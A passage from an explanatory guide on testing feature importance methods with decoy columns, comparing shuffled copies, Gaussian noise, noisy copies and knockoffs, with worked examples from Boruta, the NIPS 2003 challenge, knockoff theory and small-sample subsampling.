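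### Permuted copies or random noise

Generating random numbers is simpler than shuffling, and sometimes works just as well. The inputs of the Friedman function are uniform between 0 and 1, so new uniform draws have the same distribution as shuffled copies. In real tables, which mix yes-or-no columns, counts, categories and measurements, the choice between them matters, especially for tree-based methods.

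A tree can split a column with $m$ distinct numerical values at $m-1$ thresholds, so a yes-or-no column has one possible split and a measurement that differs in each of 50 rows has 49. The more splits the tree can try, the more likely it is that a useless column will produce a good one by luck. The problem is worse for unordered categories if the software tries every way of dividing them into two groups, since ten categories can be divided in 511 ways. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues concluded in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* (2007) that random forest importance is unreliable when features differ in their scale of measurement or number of categories.

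If a tester adds normally distributed noise to the patient table, MDI may score this noise above a shuffled cough column, and perhaps above a weak but relevant yes-or-no symptom. That would be a fault of MDI, but its size would depend on the tester's arbitrary choice of noise. Shuffled copies have the same mix of column types as the original table, so they show how much the fault matters for this table.

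The same property lets permuted copies correct the bias. *The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018) describes an earlier method that treats a feature's MDI as the sum of a true part and a part due only to the column's structure. A shuffled copy has the same structure but no true part, so subtracting its score leaves an estimate of the true part. The earlier method averaged this difference over as many as 300 forests, but the paper's own method needs only one. At each split, the forest draws candidates from both the original columns and their shuffled versions. A split on an original column adds to that feature's importance, and a split on its shuffled version subtracts from it.

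Some software converts categories into numbers by ranking them by their average outcome. Müller and colleagues found that doing this once on the full data gives columns with many categories an artificial link to the outcome, which raises their permutation importance. The tester should therefore shuffle the raw categories and then let the software rank the decoys' categories too. Shuffling after the conversion would remove the artificial link from the decoy but leave it in the original.

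The choice of noise seems to matter less for some other purposes, such as feature selection. *When Features Beat Noise* (Sinha, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for keeping only the features that reliably score higher than a few noise columns, and compares Gaussian noise with shuffled copies on five real data sets. The two versions kept the same number of features on two data sets and nearly the same number on two others. On the fifth, a credit card fraud data set, Gaussian noise led to 6 features and shuffled copies to 9, with identical prediction scores. The comparison covers which features pass a threshold, not how they rank, and the relevant features in these data sets were not known.

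### How many decoys, and when to shuffle

One copy of each column is the natural starting point, because the decoys then match the table's mix of column types exactly. A table with few columns may need more copies. Sinha and colleagues prove that if a useless feature and $l$ decoys are statistically interchangeable, the feature outscores all the decoys with probability $1/(l+1)$. That probability is one half with one decoy and one tenth with nine. They also show, under further assumptions, that adding decoys makes their method less likely to keep useless features but also less likely to keep useful ones.

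Sinha and colleagues checked the formula on two data sets after shuffling the outcome, which makes every feature useless. With one noise column, the formula predicts that the real feature will win half the time. It won 48% to 51% of the time on the fraud data, but only 28% and 40% of the time in two runs on data about airline passengers' satisfaction. The researchers attribute the deviations to chance and to dependence between resampled data sets. Another possible reason is that ratings on a short scale have far fewer distinct values than Gaussian noise, so the two may not have been interchangeable.

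Each repetition needs a fresh shuffle because a single shuffle can mislead. In *Feature Selection with the Boruta Package*, Kursa and Rudnicki (2010) ran a random forest repeatedly on ozone measurements with shuffled copies added. In at least one run, a shuffled column scored higher than two of the important features ever did. Redrawing only the decoys in each repetition, while keeping the outcome and the split fixed, also shows how much of the variation in a result comes from the shuffle.

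If the whole table is shuffled before it is split, the same decoys can be used for every split and training size. This moves some feature values from evaluation rows into training rows, which is harmless because the outcomes stay where they are. Shuffling the training and evaluation parts separately is also valid, and it is better when the two parts differ. For example, if the training rows come from winter and the evaluation rows from summer, shuffling the whole table would mix the seasons in the decoys but not in the real columns. Shuffling only the training part is a mistake, because the copies in the evaluation part would still be exact duplicates of real features.

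### Probes, shadow features and other names

Researchers have reinvented or renamed decoys several times, calling them probes, shadow features, pseudo-variables, null features, noise features and distractors. Kursa and Rudnicki credit a 2003 paper by Stoppiglia, Dreyfus, Dubois and Oussar with the idea of judging real features by comparing them with random probes.

In the same year, the organizers of a workshop competition at NIPS, a machine learning conference, used probes to grade contestants. They supplied five data sets and asked for accurate predictions from as few features as possible. In *Design of experiments for the NIPS 2003 variable selection benchmark*, Guyon (2003) describes how she built the probes, randomized the order of the columns and rows, and then split the data.

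| Data set | Task | Features | Probes | Share | Construction of the probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arcene | detect cancer from mass spectra | 10,000 | 3,000 | 30% | shuffled columns |
| Dexter | find news about corporate acquisitions | 20,000 | 10,053 | 50% | random draws imitating word frequencies |
| Dorothea | find molecules that bind to thrombin | 100,000 | 50,000 | 50% | shuffled columns |
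| Gisette | tell handwritten 4s from 9s | 5,000 | 2,500 | 50% | shuffled columns |
| Madelon | artificial classification problem | 500 | 480 | 96% | Gaussian noise |

*Result Analysis of the NIPS 2003 Feature Selection Challenge*, the organizers' account by Guyon, Gunn and colleagues, gives the share of probes in Gisette as 30%. This is probably a misprint, since Guyon's design document and the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Gisette* (2008) page both list 2,500 probes among 5,000 features.

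Most of the shuffled probes replaced real columns instead of being added alongside them. For the Dorothea dataset, Guyon ranked the features by a measure of their association with the outcome, kept the top 100,000 and shuffled the lower-ranked half of those. She acknowledged that this biased the data in favor of methods using the same measure. Shuffling a copy of every column and keeping all the originals avoids this problem.

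The competition ranked entries mainly by prediction error and used the share of probes among the selected features only to break ties. The winning entry had the lowest average error at the first deadline, 6.8%, although it used 80% of the features and nearly half of those were probes. Another entry by one of the winners had an error of 8.2% and used under 5% of the features, of which only 3% were probes. Guyon and colleagues concluded that good classification does not require eliminating meaningless features. A model's accuracy therefore does not show whether it relies on decoys.

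Boruta, the method that Kursa and Rudnicki introduced, uses decoys to select features. It calls them shadow features, and each round works as follows:

1. Add a shuffled copy of every remaining feature, with at least five copies in total.
2. Train a random forest and compute each column's permutation importance, divided by its standard deviation across trees.
3. Take the highest score among the shadows as the threshold, and give a hit to each real feature that exceeds it.
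4. Use a statistical test on the accumulated results to confirm features that beat the threshold significantly often, and remove those that fall short significantly often.
5. Discard the shadows and begin again with new ones.

On the Madelon data, Boruta confirmed exactly 20 features and rejected the other 480, after 51 forests.

Testers can use decoys to set a threshold for selecting features or to grade the importance method against a known answer. The first use assumes the method is good enough to make the comparison meaningful. *Boruta for those in a hurry* (Kursa, 2026) uses decoys both ways. Kursa adds four shuffled "nonsense" columns to a well-known table of iris measurements, then runs Boruta, which makes its own shadows of all eight columns. Boruta rejects the nonsense columns and confirms the four real measurements. This is weak evidence for Boruta's accuracy in general, because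 the nonsense columns and the shadows were made the same way. Only one group in the survey of leading NIPS entrants had added its own probes to track false selections.

### A test with up to seven decoys per feature

Zhao, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Alignment with Sparse Priors in Tabular Foundation Models*, used decoys to test models rather than importance methods. They asked whether useless columns worsen the predictions of tabular foundation models, which are trained in advance on many tables. Given a new table with known outcomes, such a model predicts the outcomes of further rows without more training.

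The researchers took 42 regression data sets from OpenML, a public repository, and kept at most 1,000 rows of each. They used about 80% of the rows as labeled examples and the rest for evaluation. They added between 0.2 and 7 decoys per original feature. For ratios of one or more, they copied the whole table and shuffled the rows of each copy, keeping each row intact and shuffling the labeled and evaluation rows separately. Each larger set of decoys contained the smaller ones, so a change in performance could not come from swapping one set for another. They randomized the column order and repeated the construction five times per data set.

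A second set of tests used 350 tasks based on the Friedman function, with 250 to 2,000 rows and four levels of noise. Here the decoys were drawn independently from a uniform distribution, and up to 35 of them were added to the five relevant features. The score was the drop in $R^2$ compared with the same task without decoys, where $R^2$ is the share of the outcome's variance that the model explains on the evaluation rows.

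| Model | Median drop in $R^2$, Friedman | Median drop in $R^2$, OpenML |
|---|---|---|
| TabDPT v1.2 | 0.0370 | 0.0713 |
| TabPFN v2 | 0.0008 | 0.0014 |
| TabPFN v2.5 | −0.0002 | 0.0011 |
| TabPFN v3 | 0.0014 | 0.0017 |
| TabICL v2 | 0.0021 | 0.0026 |

These drops are for seven decoys per feature. Without decoys, the five models performed about equally well. TabDPT lost more than TabPFN v2 on 40 of the 42 real data sets, so the gap is not due to a few unusual ones. The median difference between the two models on the real data grew with the number of decoys, from only 0.002 with one per feature to 0.012 with two, 0.027 with four and 0.070 with seven.

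A drop in accuracy does not prove that the model's predictions depend on the decoys. Zhao and colleagues measured this directly by shuffling one decoy again in the evaluation rows, leaving everything else fixed, and recording how far the predictions moved:

$$S_j=\frac{\mathrm{RMSE}\big(\hat y^{\,\mathrm{perm}(j)},\,\hat y\big)}{\mathrm{SD}(y)}$$

$\hat y$ stands for the original predictions and $\hat y^{\,\mathrm{perm}(j)}$ for the predictions after shuffling decoy $j$. The numerator is the root-mean-square difference between them, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the true outcomes. A value of 0.018 means shuffling one decoy typically changes a prediction by 1.8% of that standard deviation.

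With seven decoys per feature, the median shift on the OpenML data was 0.018 for TabDPT and 0.002 for TabPFN v2. TabDPT's shift was larger on all 42 data sets. Both models reacted about ten times as strongly to real features as to decoys, so TabDPT is not simply more sensitive to every column.

Permutation importance would miss this dependence because it measures the change in the loss, not in the predictions. Reshuffling a decoy replaces one set of meaningless values with another, so the expected loss stays the same however much the model relies on the column. Mean absolute SHAP values would reflect that reliance, so clearly positive scores for decoys may be an accurate description of a poor model rather than a fault in SHAP. The shift measure can help a tester tell the two cases apart.

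Zhao and colleagues suspected that the gap came partly from how the models represent a table. TabDPT converts each row into a single unit before processing it, whereas TabPFN v2 keeps the features separate. To isolate this, they trained two simplified models on identical linear tasks with 10 or 20 features. The row-based model's predictions were much further from the best possible than the other model's when only one feature mattered, but the difference nearly vanished when all of them did. Representation is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though. The median drop on the Friedman tasks fell from 0.147 to 0.009 across four releases of TabDPT, which also differed in training data, preprocessing and other settings.

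### Decoys can reorder the original features

Adding decoys changes the model's task, so it can also change the original features' scores. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, TabDPT became less sensitive to the relevant Friedman features as the number of decoys grew. Kursa and Rudnicki found that on the Madelon data, the important features' scores rose and separated more clearly from the rest as Boruta removed useless columns.

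In a random forest, part of the cause is that each split considers only a random subset of the columns, by default about the square root of their number in classification. With ten features, five of them relevant, a split considers three columns, and the chance that none is relevant is 8%. With seven decoys per feature, there are 80 columns, a split considers eight, and the chance rises to 58%. Most splits then must use an irrelevant column, so the relevant features receive less of the total importance.

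Claborne, Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics*, measured how added noise features affect an importance ranking. Multi-omics studies combine several kinds of molecular measurement. This one used proteins and metabolites (small molecules involved in metabolism) from 60 samples of human lung cells, half of them infected with influenza. A neural network with a separate branch for each kind of molecule predicted which samples were infected. The researchers added up to 4,000 Gaussian noise features to the metabolite data, which had at most 138 real features, and drew the means and variances of the noise from those of the real metabolites. They trained the network ten times at each noise level and ranked the molecules by SHAP.

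Claborne and colleagues compared the rankings with and without noise using a weighted version of Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. The weighting makes disagreements near the top count more. Agreement stayed generally high but fell steadily as they added noise. They suggest that more noise columns give the network more chances to find accidental combinations that reduce its training error.

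The effect of resizing the network's branches depended on their starting size. When the protein branch started with layers of 128 units, enlarging the metabolite branch and shrinking the protein branch as the researchers added noise made the ranking more stable but worsened predictions on test data. When the protein branch started with 512 units, the ranking was more stable if all the layers stayed the same size. The rankings also varied considerably between training runs that differed only in their random starting values and other random steps.

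The falling agreement shows that the ranking of these molecules changed, but not whether it became less accurate, because nobody knows the true ranking. A tester who generates the outcome has an answer key and can check accuracy too. They can train a second model on the same rows without the decoys, then compare each model's ranking of the original features with the answer key to see whether the decoys made the ranking worse.

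## Why permuted decoys are easier to reject than real irrelevant features

A permuted decoy is unrelated to the outcome and to every real column, but a real irrelevant feature is often correlated with a relevant one and, through it, with the outcome. For example, fatigue helps predict the risk score because it is correlated with fever, and shuffling fatigue removes that correlation. A method can therefore score every decoy near zero and still give fatigue credit that should go to fever.

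### Exchangeability

A decoy is a fair stand-in for an irrelevant feature only if the two are exchangeable, meaning that no method could detect a swap between them. Barber and Candès (2015), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Knockoffs*, split this into two requirements. First, swapping any set of original columns with their decoys must preserve all correlations among the columns. Second, swapping any set of irrelevant columns with their decoys must not change how the columns relate to the outcome, apart from chance. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, gives a stricter version of the first requirement, in which the swap must preserve the columns' whole joint distribution, not only their correlations.

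In *Rejoinder*, Sesia, Sabatti and Candès (2018) use an example with two features to show why shuffling fails. $X_1$ and $X_2$ are standard normal with correlation 1/2, and the outcome is $Y=X_1+\varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ has variance 1. Only $X_1$ is relevant. If the tester applies the same shuffle to both columns, the correlations are as follows.

| | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | Shuffled $X_1$ | Shuffled $X_2$ |
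|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| $X_2$ | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shuffled $X_1$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Shuffled $X_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Swapping $X_2$ with its shuffled copy changes the correlation between $X_1$ and the column in $X_2$'s place from 0.5 to about 0. The decoys are still correlated with each other because they were all shuffled into the same row order. A random shuffle leaves a given value in its own row with probability $1/n$, so the expected correlation between $X_1$ and the shuffled $X_2$ is slightly above 0, at $1/(2n)$, or 0.0017 for 300 rows.

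As a result, the second requirement fails. The covariance between $X_2$ and $Y$ is 1/2 (Sesia and colleagues mislabel this as a correlation), and $Y$ has a variance of 2, so their correlation is about 0.35. The shuffled copy of $X_2$ has almost no correlation with $Y$.

A knockoff meets both requirements. It is a synthetic copy that has the same correlations with the other features as its original does, and the tester builds it without looking at the outcome. For normally distributed features, Barber and Candès and Hemerik give formulas for constructing knockoffs. Applied to this example, with each knockoff as weakly correlated with its own original as possible, they give

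$$\tilde X_1=\frac{2X_2-X_1}{3}+U,\qquad \tilde X_2=\frac{2X_1-X_2}{3}+U$$

where $U$ is fresh normal noise with a variance of 2/3. The knockoff $\tilde X_2$ has a correlation of 0.5 with $X_1$, just as $X_2$ does, and so it has the same correlation with the outcome.

| Column | Correlation with $Y$ |
|---|---|
| $X_1$ (relevant) | 0.71 |
| $X_2$ (irrelevant) | 0.35 |
| Shuffled $X_1$, shuffled $X_2$ | 0 |
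| Knockoff of $X_1$ | 0 |
| Knockoff of $X_2$ | 0.35 |

Suppose a method scores each column by the size of its correlation with the outcome. $X_2$ outscores its knockoff only about half the time, which correctly suggests that it adds no information about the outcome beyond what the other features provide. With 300 rows, $X_2$ outscores both shuffled copies almost every time. A tester who compared the original features only with shuffled copies would conclude that $X_2$ matters.

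### Shuffled copies in place of knockoffs

Barber and Candès measured how much this harms feature selection with decoys, using the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of irrelevant features among those selected. They generated 300 rows of 100 normally distributed features, with a correlation of 0.3 between every pair. The outcome was the equally weighted sum of the first 30 features plus noise, and the target false discovery rate was 20%.

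The importance scores came from the lasso, a linear regression that penalizes the sum of the absolute coefficients. When the penalty is very high, every coefficient is zero. As the penalty falls, features enter the model one after another, starting with the one most strongly correlated with the outcome. The selection procedure has four steps:

1. Add one decoy per feature and fit the lasso over the whole range of penalties.
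2. For each feature and its decoy, take the higher of the two penalties at which they enter. Give this number a plus sign if the feature entered first and a minus sign if the decoy did.
3. For a threshold $t$, count the pairs at $+t$ or above and the pairs at $-t$ or below. The second count estimates how many of the features in the first are irrelevant.
4. Choose the lowest $t$ at which the second count is at most 20% of the first, and select the features at $+t$ or above.

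For example, if 40 features and 8 decoys pass the threshold, the estimated share of false selections is 8/40, or 20%. The estimate relies on each irrelevant feature being equally likely to enter before or after its decoy.

Over 1,000 trials, the false discovery rate was 12.29% with knockoffs and 45.61% with shuffled copies. If the procedure selected all 30 relevant features, these rates would mean about 4 false selections per trial with knockoffs and 25 with shuffled copies.

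Shuffled copies are easier to reject than real irrelevant features because they are much less correlated with the outcome. Under this design, the correlation is about 0.55 for a relevant feature and 0.51 for an irrelevant one, because each irrelevant feature is correlated with all 30 relevant ones. A shuffled copy has an expected correlation of zero, with a standard deviation of 0.06. At moderate penalties, the lasso shrinks the coefficients of the relevant features and leaves part of their signal unexplained. Many irrelevant features enter the model because they are correlated with that remainder. Shuffled copies enter only when the penalty is very low and the model has begun to fit noise. Irrelevant features therefore nearly always enter before their shuffled copies, so there are few minus signs to count, and the estimated share of false selections stays low even when the true share is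 high.

The problem occurs with ridge regression, which penalizes squared coefficients, as well as with the lasso. Sesia and colleagues simulated 1,000 rows of 1,000 features, 60 of them relevant, from a hidden Markov model, a type of model that geneticists use for DNA data. When they scored the columns by ridge regression, knockoffs scored about the same as the irrelevant originals, while shuffled copies and columns of random noise scored lower.

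### Two conditions for artificial features

Statisticians had described what a good decoy should do before knockoffs existed. In 2007, Wu, Boos and Stefanski proposed adding "pseudovariables" to a regression to control how many useless features it selects. As Sesia and colleagues recount, they set two conditions:

- Real irrelevant features and artificial ones have the same probability of selection, on average.
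- Real relevant features have the same probability of selection whether or not the artificial ones are present.

Wu, Boos and Stefanski suggested making decoys from independent noise or from shuffled rows of the original features, with or without removing any linear relation to those features. All four kinds fail the first condition when irrelevant features are correlated with relevant ones. Sesia and colleagues call the conditions a wish list, given without a method for meeting them.

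The second condition can fail even when every feature is independent. Mentch and Zhou (2020), in *Getting Better from Worse*, added noise columns to data with 100 rows and five relevant features, then applied bagging, which averages trees that may split on any column. With a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.01, the predictions kept improving as the number of noise columns rose to 250. The noise columns take some of the splits, which weakens each real feature's influence much as a penalty on coefficients would. This helps when the data are very noisy and the model would otherwise overfit. At higher signal-to-noise ratios, independent noise columns made the predictions worse. Knockoffs do not solve this problem, because they also add columns.

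This matters for LOCO, which compares models trained with and without a feature. Mentch and Zhou used a significance test based on this comparison on groups of independent noise columns. The false positive rate should have been 5%, but it reached nearly 30% when the signal was weak and the groups were large. Positive LOCO scores for decoys may therefore reflect a real improvement in accuracy, even though the decoys carry no information about the outcome.

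Replacing the noise columns with fresh draws from the same distribution, instead of removing them, brought the rate back to about 5%, but only if the replacements had the right correlations. When the noise columns had a correlation of 0.7 with relevant features and the replacements were independent, the test declared the noise important very often, except at the lowest signal-to-noise ratios. Mentch and Zhou note that shuffled copies would be the same kind of replacement.

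### Random, corrupted and second-order features

Early evidence that the type of decoy affects a comparison of methods comes from Cherepanova, Levin and colleagues (2023), in *A Performance-Driven Benchmark for Feature Selection in Tabular Deep Learning*. They added three kinds of extra features to 12 real data sets:

- random features, drawn from a normal distribution;
- corrupted features, each the average of an original feature and noise with the same standard deviation, which gives a correlation of 0.71 with the original;
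- second-order features, each the product of two randomly chosen originals.

The random features were normally distributed, and preprocessing made the original features of most data sets normally distributed too, so the random features were similar to shuffled copies of the original ones.

Cherepanova and colleagues counted how many extra features each method ranked among the top $k$, where $k$ was the number of original features. Every method ranked fewer random features in the top $k$ than corrupted or second-order ones. The methods' rankings also agreed most when the extra features were random. Both results suggest that random features are the easiest of the three to reject.

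The researchers then trained neural networks on the top $k$ features from each method and ranked the methods by the networks' accuracy. The table gives the average rank among nine options (lower is better) when three quarters of the columns were extras.

| Selection method | Random | Corrupted | Second-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of each feature on its own | 2.50 | 7.50 | 7.25 |
| Random forest (MDI) | 2.91 | 4.92 | 5.08 |
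| XGBoost | 2.08 | 2.58 | 5.00 |
| Deep Lasso | 2.33 | 1.42 | 2.17 |
| No selection | 7.41 | 7.58 | 4.92 |

XGBoost is a widely used library for ensembles of trees. Deep Lasso, introduced by Cherepanova and colleagues, trains a neural network with a penalty on its sensitivity to each feature. The first row of the table shows that testing each feature on its own worked about as well as the best methods when the extra features were random, but barely better than no selection when they were corrupted. A benchmark with only random extras would not have revealed this weakness. The test ranks features by how well each predicts the outcome alone, so it can rank a noisy copy of a strong feature above a weak original feature, even though the copy adds nothing new.

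These ranks measure how useful the selected features are for prediction, not whether a method found the relevant ones. Nobody knows which original features are relevant in these data sets, and a product of two of them may be more useful to a network than either one. The comparison also predates the tabular foundation models that Zhao and colleagues tested with permuted decoys. *SelectArena* (2026) is a newer benchmark of feature selection on real tables.

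### When permuted decoys are enough

Permuted decoys are valid when no original feature is related to the outcome, because an irrelevant feature then has no signal to pick up through its correlations. If the tester has shuffled whole rows, the decoys as a group behave just like the originals. Barber and Candès accept that permutation methods can work well in this case, and Sesia and colleagues consider them useful for testing whether a set of features has any relationship to the outcome.

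Permuted decoys also suit some questions about one feature at a time. He, Li and colleagues (2018) use them in *Null-free False Discovery Rate Control Using Decoy Permutations for Multiple Testing* to find variables, such as gene activity, that differ between patients and healthy controls. Their method scores the difference for each variable, then shuffles the variable's values among all the people and scores it again, at least once. It estimates false discoveries from the variables that score below their own shuffled versions. He, Li and colleagues prove that this controls the false discovery rate if the variables are independent. They argue that correlation does less harm here than in feature selection, because the aim is not to remove redundant variables. They agree that shuffled copies can't replace knockoffs when that is the aim.

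The dispute is therefore partly about what "irrelevant" means. In the two-feature example, $X_2$ has a marginal importance of 0.25, so a column unrelated to the outcome is the correct comparison for a method meant to measure marginal importance. The structural and conditional importance of $X_2$ are both zero, so the shuffled copy is too easy to reject if either of those is the target. A test that counts only the features used in the rule as relevant needs decoys that are harder to reject.

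Permuted decoys also take very little work to create, and some methods fail even against decoys this easy to reject. Cherepanova and colleagues measured the AUROC for separating original features from random ones. On a hand-gesture data set in which three quarters of the columns were random, random forests and XGBoost both scored 1.0. Two lasso-based methods scored just under 0.5, which is no better than guessing, and Deep Lasso scored only 0.27, although it was among the best methods on average. The tree methods' perfect scores show that the features could be separated, so the low scores reflect failures of the other methods.

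Low scores on real data need this kind of check. On another data set, Jannis, all the methods scored between 0.67 and 0.76 when half the columns were random. Some of its original features may be useless, and no method could reliably rank useless features above noise.

### Separate scores and harder decoys

The simplest remedy, which needs no new columns, is to compute one recovery AUROC for relevant features against irrelevant originals and another for relevant features against decoys. In the example with invented scores for eight columns, the overall AUROC was 11/12, or 0.92. Cough and fever outscored the decoys in all eight pairs, for an AUROC of 1, but outscored the irrelevant originals, fatigue and height, in only three of four pairs, for an AUROC of 0.75.

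The overall value is an average of these two, weighted by the numbers of irrelevant originals and decoys. If each column had seven shuffled copies instead of one and the pattern of scores stayed the same, the overall value would rise from 0.92 to 0.98, although the method would still rank fatigue above fever. A tester can therefore make almost any method look good by adding more permuted decoys.

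Separate scores help only if the table contains irrelevant originals that are correlated with relevant features. A synthetic table can include proxies by design, as in the four-role construction. For a real table, the tester can make noisy copies. If $X$ has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, Mentch and Zhou's formula for a copy with correlation $r$ is

$$N=rX+\sqrt{1-r^2}\,Z$$

where $Z$ is independent standard normal noise. Raising $r$ makes the decoy harder to reject, so the tester can check at what correlation a method begins to confuse copies with originals. Only copies of relevant features, or of features correlated with them, are harder than random noise.

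| Decoy | Correlation with its own original | Correlation with other originals | What the tester must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled copy | none | none | nothing |
| Noisy copy | $r$, chosen by the tester | $r$ times the original's | the column's mean and variance |
| Knockoff | usually kept as low as possible | same as the original's | the joint distribution of the features |

Unlike permuted decoys, harder decoys also change the answer key. Suppose a relevant feature is independent of all the others and has a conditional importance of 1. Adding a noisy copy with a correlation of 0.71 lowers that to 0.5, because the copy can supply half of the feature's contribution. Like a proxy, the copy has positive marginal and Shapley importance. A tester who uses a graded key has to recompute it after adding the decoys.

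### What knockoffs cost and when they fail

Knockoffs come closest to real irrelevant features, but the tester has to know how the features are jointly distributed. The tester knows this for a synthetic table of normal features, having chosen the distribution, but has to estimate it for a real table. Researchers disagree about how much errors in the estimate matter. Sesia and colleagues report that knockoffs usually tolerate them quite well. Roquero Gimenez, Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *Knockoffs for the Mass*, agree about small errors but show that a crude approximation can break the guarantee on false discoveries even in simple settings. Borgonovo and colleagues say that knockoffs do not match the distribution of the original variables in most realistic cases. Hemerik warns that the false discovery rate may far exceed its target when there are many features and the tester has to estimate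 their correlations.

These errors matter less in a test with a generated outcome, because the tester needs only decoys that are about as hard to reject as irrelevant original features, not a guarantee. Since the tester knows which original features are irrelevant, they can check this directly by comparing those features' scores with the scores of their knockoffs.

A common shortcut for real tables is to draw the knockoffs as if the features were normally distributed, matching only their means and correlations. Unlike shuffling, this doesn't keep each column's original values. The knockoff of a yes-or-no column such as fever would contain decimals, and MDI tends to favor columns with many distinct values.

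Strong correlation causes a different problem by making even relevant features hard to distinguish from their knockoffs, especially in a small training set. If two features have a correlation of $\rho$ above 0.5, Barber and Candès's construction with equal correlations cannot bring the correlation between each feature and its own knockoff below $2\rho-1$, which is 0.8 at $\rho=0.9$. In the extreme case, as Roquero Gimenez and colleagues point out, an exact copy of the table satisfies the definition of a knockoff but can never reveal a relevant feature. Sesia and colleagues argue that the difficulty is a limit of the data, not a defect of knockoffs, since no method can identify which of two nearly identical features matters. They suggest testing such features as a group.

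Making the knockoffs as different as possible from their originals can make a relevant feature appear unimportant. In the two-feature example, the formulas imply that $X_1=X_2+\tilde X_2-\tilde X_1$. A model that has $X_2$ and both knockoffs can therefore reconstruct $X_1$ exactly, so $X_1$, the only relevant feature, has a conditional importance of zero. Allowing a slightly higher correlation between each feature and its knockoff avoids this.

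The number of rows can also limit the use of knockoffs. Barber and Candès's original construction needs at least twice as many rows as features, so 50 training rows would allow only 25 features. With fewer rows, but still more rows than features, it requires an estimate of the noise. The later model-X knockoffs don't have this limit because they start from the distribution of the features. But finding knockoffs that differ enough from their originals takes a lot of computation when there are many features, and Hemerik notes that users have to trade some statistical power for speed.

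*Semi-knockoffs* (2026) describes a less demanding alternative, which draws new values for one feature at a time from its distribution given all the others. The new column must match only that conditional distribution, whereas knockoffs must remain exchangeable for every set of features at once. The paper also warns against training a model on the original columns alone and then substituting a knockoff for one of them, because the false-discovery guarantee requires a symmetry that this comparison lacks. Barber and Candès's lasso procedure avoids this problem by fitting the originals and knockoffs together.

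## Reducing the training size

A shuffled column's correlation with the outcome shrinks toward zero as the number of rows grows, so permuted decoys are easiest to reject on large samples. With enough rows, most importance methods rank the relevant features above nearly every decoy, so their scores are all close to the maximum. Reducing the training set leads to more mistakes, which makes the methods easier to tell apart.

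Many users also have few rows. *Validity of Feature Importance in Low-Performing Machine Learning for Tabular Biomedical Data* (Lee, Baruzzo and colleagues, 2024) used six medical data sets with 198 to 1,569 rows each, and the lung-cell study by Claborne and colleagues had 60 samples.

Training on fewer rows mainly tests how much chance variation in the data affects a method's results. It is a weaker test for errors that persist in large samples, such as the inflated permutation importance of correlated features.

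### Subsampling procedure

The tester generates the outcome and the decoys for the whole table and then works through these steps:

1. Set aside a large evaluation set, such as 5,000 rows, and use it at every training size.
2. Put the remaining rows in random order. Take the first 50, 100, 300 and 1,000 as training sets, so that each set contains the smaller ones.
3. At each size, train the model and record its accuracy on the evaluation set. Then compute the importance scores and the recovery AUROCs, one against the decoys and one against the irrelevant original features.
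4. Repeat everything, perhaps 30 times, with a new row order, new decoys and a new choice of relevant features. Report the spread of the results as well as the average.

Nesting the training sets reduces the risk that a difference between two sizes comes from an unusual batch of rows. Using the same evaluation set at every size keeps the error from the evaluation rows constant. Burk and colleagues simulated 5,000 rows and used two thirds for training and one third for computing importance. That split works at a single size, but a tester who shrank the whole table to 150 rows and kept the same proportions would have only 50 evaluation rows. The ranking could then get worse because the model learned less or because the importance estimates became noisier.

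The tester should also choose the model settings again at each training size, by the same procedure, because a tree that must keep at least 20 rows in each leaf can split 50 rows only once. With a rare outcome, a small sample may contain no positive cases. If 15% of patients have the outcome, about a fifth of ten-row samples will have none.

Repetition matters because a single run can rank features poorly. *RoSHAP* (2026) describes a simulation with 1,000 features in which a single SHAP run placed only four relevant features in the top 12 and missed the one with the strongest signal. Combining ten runs on bootstrap samples, which are drawn from the same rows with replacement, put eight relevant features in the top 12. Combining 1,000 runs also put eight there, but raised the lowest-ranked relevant feature from 317th place to 85th.

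### How strong a chance correlation can get

With $n$ rows, a decoy's chance correlation with the outcome has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a single decoy's correlation stays within $2.5/\sqrt{n}$ of zero 98.8% of the time. With 50 independent decoys, there is only about a 54% chance that all the correlations stay within that range, so the strongest is typically about $2.5/\sqrt{n}$ in absolute value.

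Suppose a relevant feature has a true correlation of 0.2 with the outcome. This is the correlation each feature would have under a linear rule with 20 equally strong, independent features and a signal-to-noise ratio of 4. The relevant feature's sample correlation also varies, and with 100 rows it usually falls between 0 and 0.4. The last two columns of the table give the approximate probability that the relevant feature has a larger sample correlation, in absolute value, than one decoy and than all 50 decoys.

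| Training rows | Standard error for a decoy | Typical strongest of 50 decoys | Relevant feature beats one decoy | Relevant feature beats all 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 73% | 15% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 86% | 32% |
| 300 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 99% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.08 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At 1,000 rows, even a method that uses only correlations makes almost no mistakes, so this kind of test can't show that a more sophisticated method is better. At 100 rows, the strongest decoy usually scores higher than the relevant feature.

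The number of rows matters more here than the number of decoys. With 100 rows, increasing the number of decoys from 50 to 500 raises their typical maximum from 0.25 to about 0.32, while cutting the number of rows from 1,000 to 100 triples that maximum. *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) also warns that irrelevant features are more likely to look relevant in small samples, especially when there are many features. Decoys made by shuffling whole rows remain correlated with one another, so their maximum is typically somewhat lower than in the table.

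A model that uses all the features can do better than these figures. If it has learned the effects of the other 19 relevant features exactly, it can subtract them from the outcome. The last feature then explains 4 of the remaining 24 percentage points of variance, so its correlation rises from 0.2 with the outcome to 0.41 with the remainder, while a decoy's correlation does not increase. With few rows, though, the model will not have learned the other features' effects well, and a flexible model can also fit many accidental patterns that a simple correlation would not pick up.

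### Cutting rows and cutting features

Lee and colleagues asked whether a model has to be accurate for its importance ranking to be meaningful. They made random forests less accurate by removing either rows or features, and compared the effects on the ranking.

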